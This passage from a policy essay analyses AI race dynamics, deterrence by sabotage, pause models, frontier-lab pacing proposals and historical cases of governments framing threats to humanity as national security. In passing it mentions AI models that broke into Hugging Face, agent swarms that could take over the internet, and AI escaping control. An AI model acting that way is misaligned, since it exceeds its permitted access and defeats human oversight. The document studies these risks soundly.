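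A security measure is more likely to make AI less safe when it works by leaving a rival worse off. China benefits if an American laboratory keeps its model weights from terrorists, but a ban on chip exports hurts China, which may respond by building AI faster or refusing to discuss safety. The ban could still make the world safer if Americans used the extra time for testing, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for an American lead depends on their doing so.

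### A lead that buys time

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, until some country has superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a decisive military advantage. He argues that if the United States were only two months ahead of China at that point, it could not stop to fix a problem without risking its lead. With a lead of a year or two, it could use some of that time for safety. He therefore wants the government to impose strict security on the laboratories and eventually take charge of developing superintelligence.

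He doubts a treaty could provide the same extra time. Governments that understood how dangerous superintelligence was would also understand how much power it offered, and each would fear that the other was about to break the agreement and race ahead. He does want a deal with China, but only once the American side is clearly winning and can offer to share the benefits.

Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote a paper calling the race to superintelligence self-defeating, replied that Aschenbrenner's essay helps to create the race it describes. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. If American officials adopt this language and start a secret national project, Chinese officials will have good reason to start one too, and Aschenbrenner's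 prediction will come true partly because people believed it.

The word counts show whom Aschenbrenner wanted to protect, or at least whom he wanted to persuade, but they don't show that he is wrong. Someone who thinks an American victory is humanity's best hope will write mostly about America. Futerman also conceded overlooking the passage on why treaties would be unstable.

The charge that the essay brings about the race it predicts is more serious, but the race has other causes. Futerman reasoned that if only a government can afford advanced AI, the race won't happen until somebody persuades one to pay. Private investors have since funded a great deal of advanced AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash. Security framing didn't start that competition, though it can add public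 money, secrecy and a reason to refuse talks.

Aschenbrenner's plan requires the government to treat AI as a struggle for national survival until it wins the lead, and then to stop treating it that way so it can use the lead to work on safety. Futerman doubts that the government could make this switch, and points out that the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb project had failed. A rival may also attack before the switch. If superintelligence can defeat even a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner believes, a nuclear-armed state that sees it coming has a motive to strike first.

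### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) want to use states' fear of a rival's AI to restrain them all. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that any great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. It would spy on the project and use cyberattacks to corrupt the training run or damage the power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre.

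"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from a reckless bid for dominance, whether or not it cares about humanity. The paper opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI because such a project would be hard to hide and would invite attack. It also recommends that governments make clear what would trigger sabotage, build data centres away from cities, and keep AI chips and model weights from terrorists.

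The attack on data centres that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warned of is, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat that keeps governments careful.

The scheme assumes that a rival can recognise a dangerous project in time, that sabotage would set it back by more than a few weeks, and that the victim would not treat sabotage as the start of a war. The first assumption looks the weakest. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that is about to produce something dangerous may look much like the previous one, and a project that advances through better algorithms gives spies less to see than one that needs a new power station. Deterrence also does little about accidents with systems that nobody expects to dominate the world, such as the models that broke into Hugging Face, which would probably not have provoked a Chinese attack.

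### A pause out of self-interest

Governments might also hold back because the risks of racing outweigh the gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racer wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries. A state that pauses and still wins avoids this risk.

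If two equally capable states both pause, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races instead, its chance rises to 82%, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% of that, or about 12%. Racing therefore raises its chance of winning by 32 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by about 12. By the earlier rule, P < Q × R ÷ C, racing is worthwhile only if losing would be more than 39% as bad as the catastrophe.

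The table applies the paper's equations to three kinds of state and converts the results into the same terms. "Leader" means a state with a 90% chance of winning if both sides are equally cautious.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses, provided losing is at most this bad compared with catastrophe | Pauses even if the rival races, provided losing is at most this bad |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 39% | 10% |
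| Leader | 100% or more | 51% |
| Follower | 21% | 6% |

For two equal states, the outcome depends on how bad losing the race is compared with catastrophe. If losing is less than 10% as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. Between 10% and 39%, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same, and above 39%, both race.

The numbers partly support Aschenbrenner. A leader would still pause alone even when losing would be half as bad as catastrophe, whereas a competitor in an even race would keep racing. But the same gap makes the follower harder to persuade to pause, because it needs speed to catch up. When losing is between 21% and 51% as bad as catastrophe, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader's chance of winning then drops from 90% to 67%, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, compared with 15% if both raced.

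Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also favours pausing. If the uncertainty in the model doubles, a state evenly matched with its rival will join a mutual pause if losing the race is no more than 57% as bad as catastrophe. Officials who insist that superintelligence can be built are therefore encouraging a race.

Most of these results depend on how officials compare an AI catastrophe with losing to a rival, and emergency framing can change that comparison. A government that fears AI more than it fears its rival can choose a moratorium out of self-interest alone. National securitization pushes the other way, because once officials believe that losing would be as bad as catastrophe, equal states race in every version of the model above. The model therefore gives good reason to think that national interest can produce restraint, though little reason to expect it from fear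 of a rival.

The model also makes pausing look unusually attractive. In the model, a state that pauses can still win and takes no risk, so the "moratorium" is really a slow, perfectly safe race. A ban that stopped both countries from building superintelligence would also remove the prize. Each state moves only once, and the model leaves out the difficulty of checking whether the other has paused. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

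Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, Biden's 2023 executive order and the international AI safety summits. These are weak evidence of a lasting change, because the next administration revoked the order and signing a summit declaration requires very little of a government.

### Emergency language about AI itself

People inside the AI companies have also warned about their own products. Roussel and colleagues note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability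 to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The letter describes an urgent danger to society at large, with no foreign enemy. It asks for preparation, which is hardly an exceptional measure, and does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and endorsed the letter, thinks it was deliberately vague so that people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody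 would close it immediately.

The break-in at Hugging Face gave the letter much of its force. It alarmed even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who paused some of the company's training and said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He wrote that asking for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He argued that current models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could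 greatly reduce the risk.

His proposals for legislation followed on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles:

- companies assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders test and audit the models;
- independent evaluators work inside the companies;
- a speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement; and
- the government paces the frontier, with the power to block models that are too dangerous.

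Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait on its own, which Lifland expects would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

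Amodei presents AI itself as the danger, but he rejects a pause because authoritarian states must not "build AI first", so each fear limits how he responds to the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls and believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument, and it allows only as much caution as the American lead gives time for. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he would pause research soon and seek an agreement with China.

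David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

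It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic supports regulation out of self-interest. Karpf wrote in September that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. A leading company might well like a rule that slows everyone at once. But a waiting period for much stronger models would mainly restrict whoever builds the best ones, and a law limited to frontier companies would spare most of the small developers Sacks worries about. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence against lawsuits. A company looking for protection would more likely ask for the opposite. A rule can also reduce risk even if the company backing it profits from it.

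Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but it handles tail risk poorly because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and there may be nobody left to sue after a large enough catastrophe.

CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported that in September Sacks had also said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". The securitizing move had thus failed to persuade one of the officials whose support would have helped most. Other company leaders backed the move. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans. By early December the companies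 had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement.

### Regulation without an emergency

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI without waiting for agreement on whether there is an emergency. The laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Their approach is close to the risk-based one that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer. California's law is a year old, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing it to matter well beyond California.

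Laws like these avoid much of what makes emergency framing dangerous. They make information public, while emergencies tend to keep it secret, so officials are less likely to underestimate P. They name no enemy, so they give China no new reason to race. They also don't depend on keeping people frightened, which may help them last.

But a company can report its risks accurately and still accept far too many of them. Under a disclosure law, someone still has to set a risk threshold and stop projects that exceed it. The American nuclear regulator did not adopt numerical safety goals until after Three Mile Island. If Amodei is right that AI could do catastrophic damage within a year, regulators who learn from accidents may act too late. State laws also can't bind a developer in China, so they do little to reassure an American company that fears a rival will overtake it if it slows down.

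## Historical cases of threats to humanity treated as national security

A government that restrains a dangerous technology alone may fall behind one that doesn't, so rivals usually have to agree on limits. They have tried this for nuclear weapons, germ warfare, the ozone layer and the climate, with mixed results. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten such attempts in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). Futerman's reply to Aschenbrenner relies heavily on the dissertation because it appears to show that efforts to protect humanity fail when officials put the nation first.

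### Ten attempts to protect humanity

Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action that offers hope of survival, but states fail to do enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger". The definition excludes dangers that nobody credible had raised.

Sears's test is stricter than the Copenhagen School's because it requires a sufficient response as well as an audience that accepts the securitizing move. This makes the dissertation more useful for studying accepted risk, but the test depends on a judgment about how much is enough, and "reduce" and "neutralize" are very different standards. A treaty that keeps the number of nuclear powers at nine instead of thirty reduces the danger of nuclear war but does not come close to neutralizing it.

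| Case | Sears's verdict | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Talks in 1946 produced no agreement |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Success, at least in part | A 1968 treaty limited it, though nine states now have the bomb |
| Biological weapons | Success, at least in part | A 1972 treaty banned them |
| Nuclear winter | Success, at least in part | The superpowers began deep cuts in the late 1980s |
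| Ozone hole | Success, at least in part | A 1987 treaty led to a phase-out of the main chemicals |
| Global warming | Failure | Treaties in 1992 and 1997 did not stop emissions from rising |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No nuclear-armed state joined the 2017 treaty |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | The great powers agreed on no common response |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Declarations multiplied, but emissions stayed high |
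| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Governments missed most of their own targets |

(Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked out sunlight and ruined harvests around the world.)

Sears blamed the failures on a lack of consensus among the great powers. According to Belfield's memorial essay *Nathan Sears* (2023), he counted the United States, Russia and China as today's great powers because they have the material means to destroy humanity. In each case, calls for mutual restraint under macrosecuritization competed with calls for supremacy under national securitization. When the national framing won, the great powers could not agree that protecting humanity came first, and the response fell short.

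Part of this explanation is nearly true by definition. Governments that agree a threat to humanity overrides their other concerns and demands extraordinary action have already done much of what Sears counts as success. History can test the other part, the claim that framing the threat as a national security issue prevents governments from agreeing.

### How atomic control failed

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is probably the closest precedent for AI, because it concerned a new technology with enormous military value. As Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, scientists in several countries had known in advance that the bomb might have tremendous implications, and they raced to build it anyway. After Hiroshima, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some for a world government. The United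 Nations General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on the problem.

In March 1946, an American group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. The group argued that inspectors would struggle to tell whether a country was misusing a plant it was allowed to run. If only the authority could run such plants, the discovery of one under national control would be enough to warn other countries.

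President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto, and on June 14 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes these words at its start. It is hard to find a clearer macrosecuritizing move by a great-power official. But under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working.

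Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. Each side was asking the other to take the larger risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept inspection while only the United States had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

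Meanwhile, both governments prepared for the talks to fail. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on July 1, 1946, during the talks, and a month later Truman signed a law that stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, a wartime partner. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

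This sequence fits Sears's account. An official spoke for humanity, the other great power did not accept the proposal, and both sides took national measures. It also shows that official language can reveal little about a government's priorities, because anyone who read only Baruch's speech would have concluded that the United States had put humanity first.

It is harder to say whether national framing caused the failure. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) argues that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. The quarrel over who should disarm first would also have troubled any two governments that distrusted each other, whether or not they talked about survival. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) compares nuclear weapons with climate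 change and offers another explanation, that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, which roughly means treating them as permanent.

### A tail risk in wartime

The wartime atomic bomb project also had to consider a small risk of global catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. His fellow physicist Hans Bethe soon found strong reasons why it could not. The best-known technical report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first explosions. It finds that the hot gas would lose more energy as radiation than the reaction would release, but recommends further work because the argument was complex and experimental data were poor. It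 gives no probability of disaster. The often-quoted figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that anyone had treated the question as a matter of odds. Compton's 1956 memoir gives no such threshold, but in it he recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If he remembered correctly, he would accept only a very low risk of catastrophe even in wartime, because he thought it far worse than losing the war. However, a few scientists settled the matter in secret, and the public had no say.

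### Why the ozone treaty was easier

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, governments agreed to phase the gases out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is recovering.

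The CFC treaty is the most complete success of the ten cases, but it is weak evidence that concern for humanity can override a national framing. CFCs gave no country a military advantage, so hardly anyone had a reason to argue that national survival depended on them. Substitutes were affordable, and a few large firms made most of the product. The treaty also looks more like Corry's risk-based politics than an emergency measure, because governments started with a moderate cut and adjusted it over many years.

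Biological weapons are a better comparison with AI than threats that have no military use. President Nixon unilaterally renounced them in 1969. His advisers saw little use for them in a country that had nuclear weapons, and worried that weaker states might adopt them as a cheap substitute. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention that banned them but included no system of inspections.

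Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, doubts that the effort to ban biological weapons was a success. The Soviet Union violated the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The great powers had made the right statements and signed a treaty, and the United States had destroyed its weapons, yet the danger from Soviet laboratories grew. A study that covered only the period up to the signing would have concluded that governments were accepting less risk.

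Belfield also suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a success that Sears left out. The superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit these defences, partly because each feared that effective ones would tempt the other to strike first. That agreement did not last either, since the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

Nuclear winter is another doubtful success. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk enormously since 1986, but the end of the Cold War explains this at least as well as the scientists' warnings do. The remaining weapons could still cause a nuclear winter. Lewis-Jones treats it as a present danger and cites a war game about Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange between the United States and China.

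A few reasonable changes of judgement would alter Sears's results considerably. He counted four full or partial successes in ten cases, but only two remain if biological weapons and nuclear winter count as failures.

### Framing, rivalry or cost

The dissertation covers only ten cases, and one scholar judged the outcomes, so it can suggest an explanation but can't do much to rule out others. A stronger study would have several people judge the cases independently, without knowing which framing had won, and check how often they agreed.

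The larger difficulty is that rivalry may produce both the national security framing and the failure to reach an agreement. Hostile governments describe each other as threats, and they also struggle to verify agreements or trust each other to keep them. If so, changing the language would do little while the hostility remained. To separate the effects of rivalry and framing, a researcher would need cases in which rivalry was about equally strong but officials framed the danger differently. Archival evidence that a leader had been ready to agree but backed out because of the national security argument would be even better.

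The dates also make it harder to explain these outcomes by rivalry among the great powers. All four cases that Sears counts as successes began during the Cold War, whereas efforts to limit global warming fell short in the 1990s, when relations among the great powers were unusually good. A defender of the theory could explain the successes by pointing out that the treaties of 1968 and 1972 came as tensions were easing and that Soviet-American relations were improving again by 1987, but this wouldn't explain why the climate treaties did so little.

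How much governments had to give up explains the cases about as well. They gave up things they could do without. CFCs had substitutes, and biological weapons added little to an American arsenal that already included hydrogen bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. But international control of atomic weapons would have taken away the most powerful weapon in the world, and stopping global warming meant replacing the fuels that ran nearly every economy.

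AI looks like a hard case under any of these explanations. Sears counted it among the failures, because states had treated it as a means to national supremacy and the great powers had not agreed that it threatened humanity. He defended the dissertation in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. He died the following year, while planning a paper on superintelligence and great-power politics. His verdict shows that nobody had persuaded the great powers by 2022, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody could, because few people with authority had seriously tried.

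AI may also be harder to control than nuclear weapons were. Acheson and Lilienthal's plan depended on large plants that inspectors could recognise. But AI "escapes easy counting" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), and measurements of a system's capabilities are imprecise.

The explanations suggest different remedies. If framing is the main obstacle, people who fear AI should avoid talking about beating China. If the main obstacle is the value lost by limiting AI, they would do better to look for limits that give up little of it, or for ways to make the benefits available without a race. Lewis-Jones goes further, arguing that efforts to protect humanity from nuclear war will succeed only if states see them as serving their own national security. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons fits that view, since his reasons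 had a lot to do with American advantage. National framing would then be harmful mainly when it makes a country's safety depend on being ahead.

### Who speaks for humanity

Sears set out the idea of "existential security", which takes the survival of humanity as its aim, in a 2020 article, and he wanted governments to adopt it. In a reply, *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that the idea could serve the powerful. Somebody has to decide what threatens humanity and what everyone must do about it, and whoever does so gains power. The result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They point to a long record of violence committed in the name of humanity and civilisation.

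They also worry about combining the urgency of a threat with the breadth of a risk. An enemy army is a limited target for emergency powers, but almost any laboratory or piece of knowledge could contribute to some future disaster. Their example is the "vulnerable world hypothesis" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers whether civilisation might need extremely thorough surveillance to stop individuals from using destructive technologies. If a government accepted this reasoning, its emergency powers would have few obvious limits.

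The nuclear cases give some support to the warning that a state can invoke humanity to serve its own interests. Moscow could see the Baruch Plan as a way to freeze an American monopoly, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only some of its members to have nuclear weapons. A country that leads in AI could similarly propose a freeze in humanity's name that would keep it in the lead.

But an unfair rule can make people safer. The world would probably be more dangerous if thirty countries had nuclear weapons, even though the treaty that helped prevent this favours five countries. Hobson and Corry don't estimate how often appeals to humanity have done more harm than good, so their argument is a better reason to watch who writes the rules than to have none. Unfairness can also weaken an agreement, because the countries it disadvantages have a motive to leave. Sears accepted part of the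 criticism, writing to Belfield in 2020 that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" to create a single humanity.

### How a danger becomes permanent

Governments' failure to control nuclear weapons at the start doesn't explain why they have kept them for eighty years. Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham who builds on Sears's work, argues that the weapons became locked in for two reasons.

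When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about how dangerous they were. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on the weapons, and giving them up had become hard. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

Governments accept the risk of nuclear war partly because many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer. A nuclear war would be far worse than the wars these weapons prevent, but the benefit comes every year, while the disaster may not come for a long time. Each generation can therefore accept a small yearly risk and leave most of the expected harm to people not yet born.

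The table illustrates how such a risk accumulates. The yearly figures are made up, and the calculation assumes that each year's chance does not depend on what happened in earlier years.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Over 4 years | Over 25 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% at first, halving every 25 years | 3.9% | 22% | 38% | 39% |

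If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one within a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A president with a four-year term faces a risk of less than 4%, and may think that worth accepting to avoid a conventional war. The next president faces the same choice. In the earlier model, leaving out future generations reduces C, the harm from a catastrophe, just as leaving out foreigners does.

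Rendall doesn't think ordinary people calculate so coldly. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. Research from the 1980s found that Americans saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about, whereas they saw unemployment and inflation as immediate problems.

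Rendall and colleagues call the eventual failure of nuclear deterrence a "statistical near-certainty". That holds if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but if the yearly risk falls fast enough, the cumulative risk levels off well short of certainty, as the last row of the table shows. Governments can also reduce the damage a nuclear war would do. Rendall argued in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (2007) that most people who trust deterrence but expect wars to continue should want deep cuts in arsenals, even if smaller arsenals made deterrence less stable.

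Because of lock-in, governments can also accept great risks outside emergencies. Fear of Germany helped get the atomic bomb built, and fear of the Soviet Union helped defeat international control. Much of the risk since then has come from routine operations, with crews on alert every day and a public that seldom thinks about them. When a government stops calling something an emergency, it may just have got used to the danger.

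Rendall thinks the same could happen with AI. Rendall and colleagues dispute the common expectation that the worst will be over once researchers make the first superintelligent system safe. They argue that the system might not stay safe, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that are not, and that early success could make governments and companies complacent. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung that is, and each safe step can look like a reason to take another.

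Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will do little to prevent an AI from escaping control, but Rendall and colleagues point out that they are also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

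## American official language on AI since 2023

American officials have described AI as a danger to manage, a race to win and, in one Pentagon memo, something to handle as if the country were at war. Language is only the first of the four steps from words to accepted risk, but it shows which dangers officials chose to mention and sometimes which ones they told their staff to accept.

### What word counts can show

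Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conducted the most systematic study of this language. They chose twenty-five texts by government bodies, American technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

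Their clearest contrast is between President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress set up the commission to advise lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired it. Each figure below is a share of all codings in that document.

| Code | Biden's 2023 order | Commission's report |
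|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that an institution's job shapes its language, so security bodies talk about threats while the Biden White House talked mostly about risks. The codes that appeared together also suggest two separate ways of talking about AI. Regulation appeared with risk 66 times and with threat 7 times, a gap only partly explained by risk being about three times as common overall. The code "catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization", so catastrophe and the armed forces were apparently discussed separately.

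It is unclear which commission report they coded. Their bibliography lists the interim report of November 2019, but they count 696 references to China, which would be about seven per page in a report of only about a hundred pages. The final report of March 2021 is much more likely, since it has more than 750 pages. Either way, they compare a presidential order with an advisory report at least two and a half years older, which is weak evidence of how official language has changed since 2023.

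The codes also seem to measure a document's subject as much as its authors' attitude. The highest militarization score that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention, 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service. That is four times the commission's score, yet the service briefs legislators and does not recommend policies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also do not report checking whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way.

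They considered whether the party in power explains the language better than the type of institution does, and called the evidence inconclusive. Threat language was more common in Donald Trump's first term and risk language under Biden, but one of Trump's orders from 2020 did not fit the pattern.

A count doesn't show whether an official wants regulation or is complaining about it. It also doesn't show a measure's legal basis. Biden's order, the study's example of regulatory language, based its reporting rule for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The study stops before Trump's second term, so later documents have to be read one at a time.

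### Biden's "responsible speed"

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. In it, he warned that the government risked losing ground to unnamed "strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed". He also warned that people could misuse AI, and that it could do harm "even without malicious intent" if systems lacked protections.

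He ordered measures against both. To keep the American lead, agencies would speed up visas for skilled foreigners, help build computing facilities and protect AI companies from spies. To reduce the danger from AI, the government's AI Safety Institute would seek to test at least two of the most capable models before their release. The tests, which were voluntary for the companies, would cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the creation of other dangerous models. The Energy Department would test separately for nuclear risks.

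Biden also listed nine kinds of risk from the government's own use of AI, including physical accidents, poor performance and officials trusting a machine too readily. Agencies had to prohibit some uses and apply minimum safeguards to others. But they also had to create a process for waiving those safeguards when critical missions required it, so waivers for military AI predate those of the Trump administration.

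Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, sounded more alarmed when he presented the memorandum to officers at the National Defense University. According to the White House transcript, he named China, warned that the American lead was "not guaranteed" and told the officers they had "no time to lose". He said the United States could have the best team and still lose because it did not put the team on the field.

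Sullivan denied that safety would slow the country down. He argued that early railways could run trains faster after adopting safety standards because people had more confidence in the trains. Officers will similarly be slow to use an AI system they distrust. But his argument doesn't help someone decide whether to wait when officers already want a system and its tests would take another month.

Sullivan also reported that American and Chinese experts had met in Geneva that May to discuss the risks of AI, and said the United States should always be willing to talk. He said experts were divided between those who expected explosive progress within the decade and those who expected a plateau, and that he had to prepare for the whole range. This is mostly the language of risk as Corry describes it, although it also refers to a rival. The memorandum's classified annex on adversaries' use of AI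 may use harsher language.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published a month later, was much more drastic. It called for a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

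The commissioners saw China as the threat. They wrote that its technological progress endangered American economic and military leadership, could weaken deterrence in the Pacific and might "tip the global balance of power". They also thought that some technologies favour whoever develops them first. In the earlier model, that belief raises Q, the benefit of speed.

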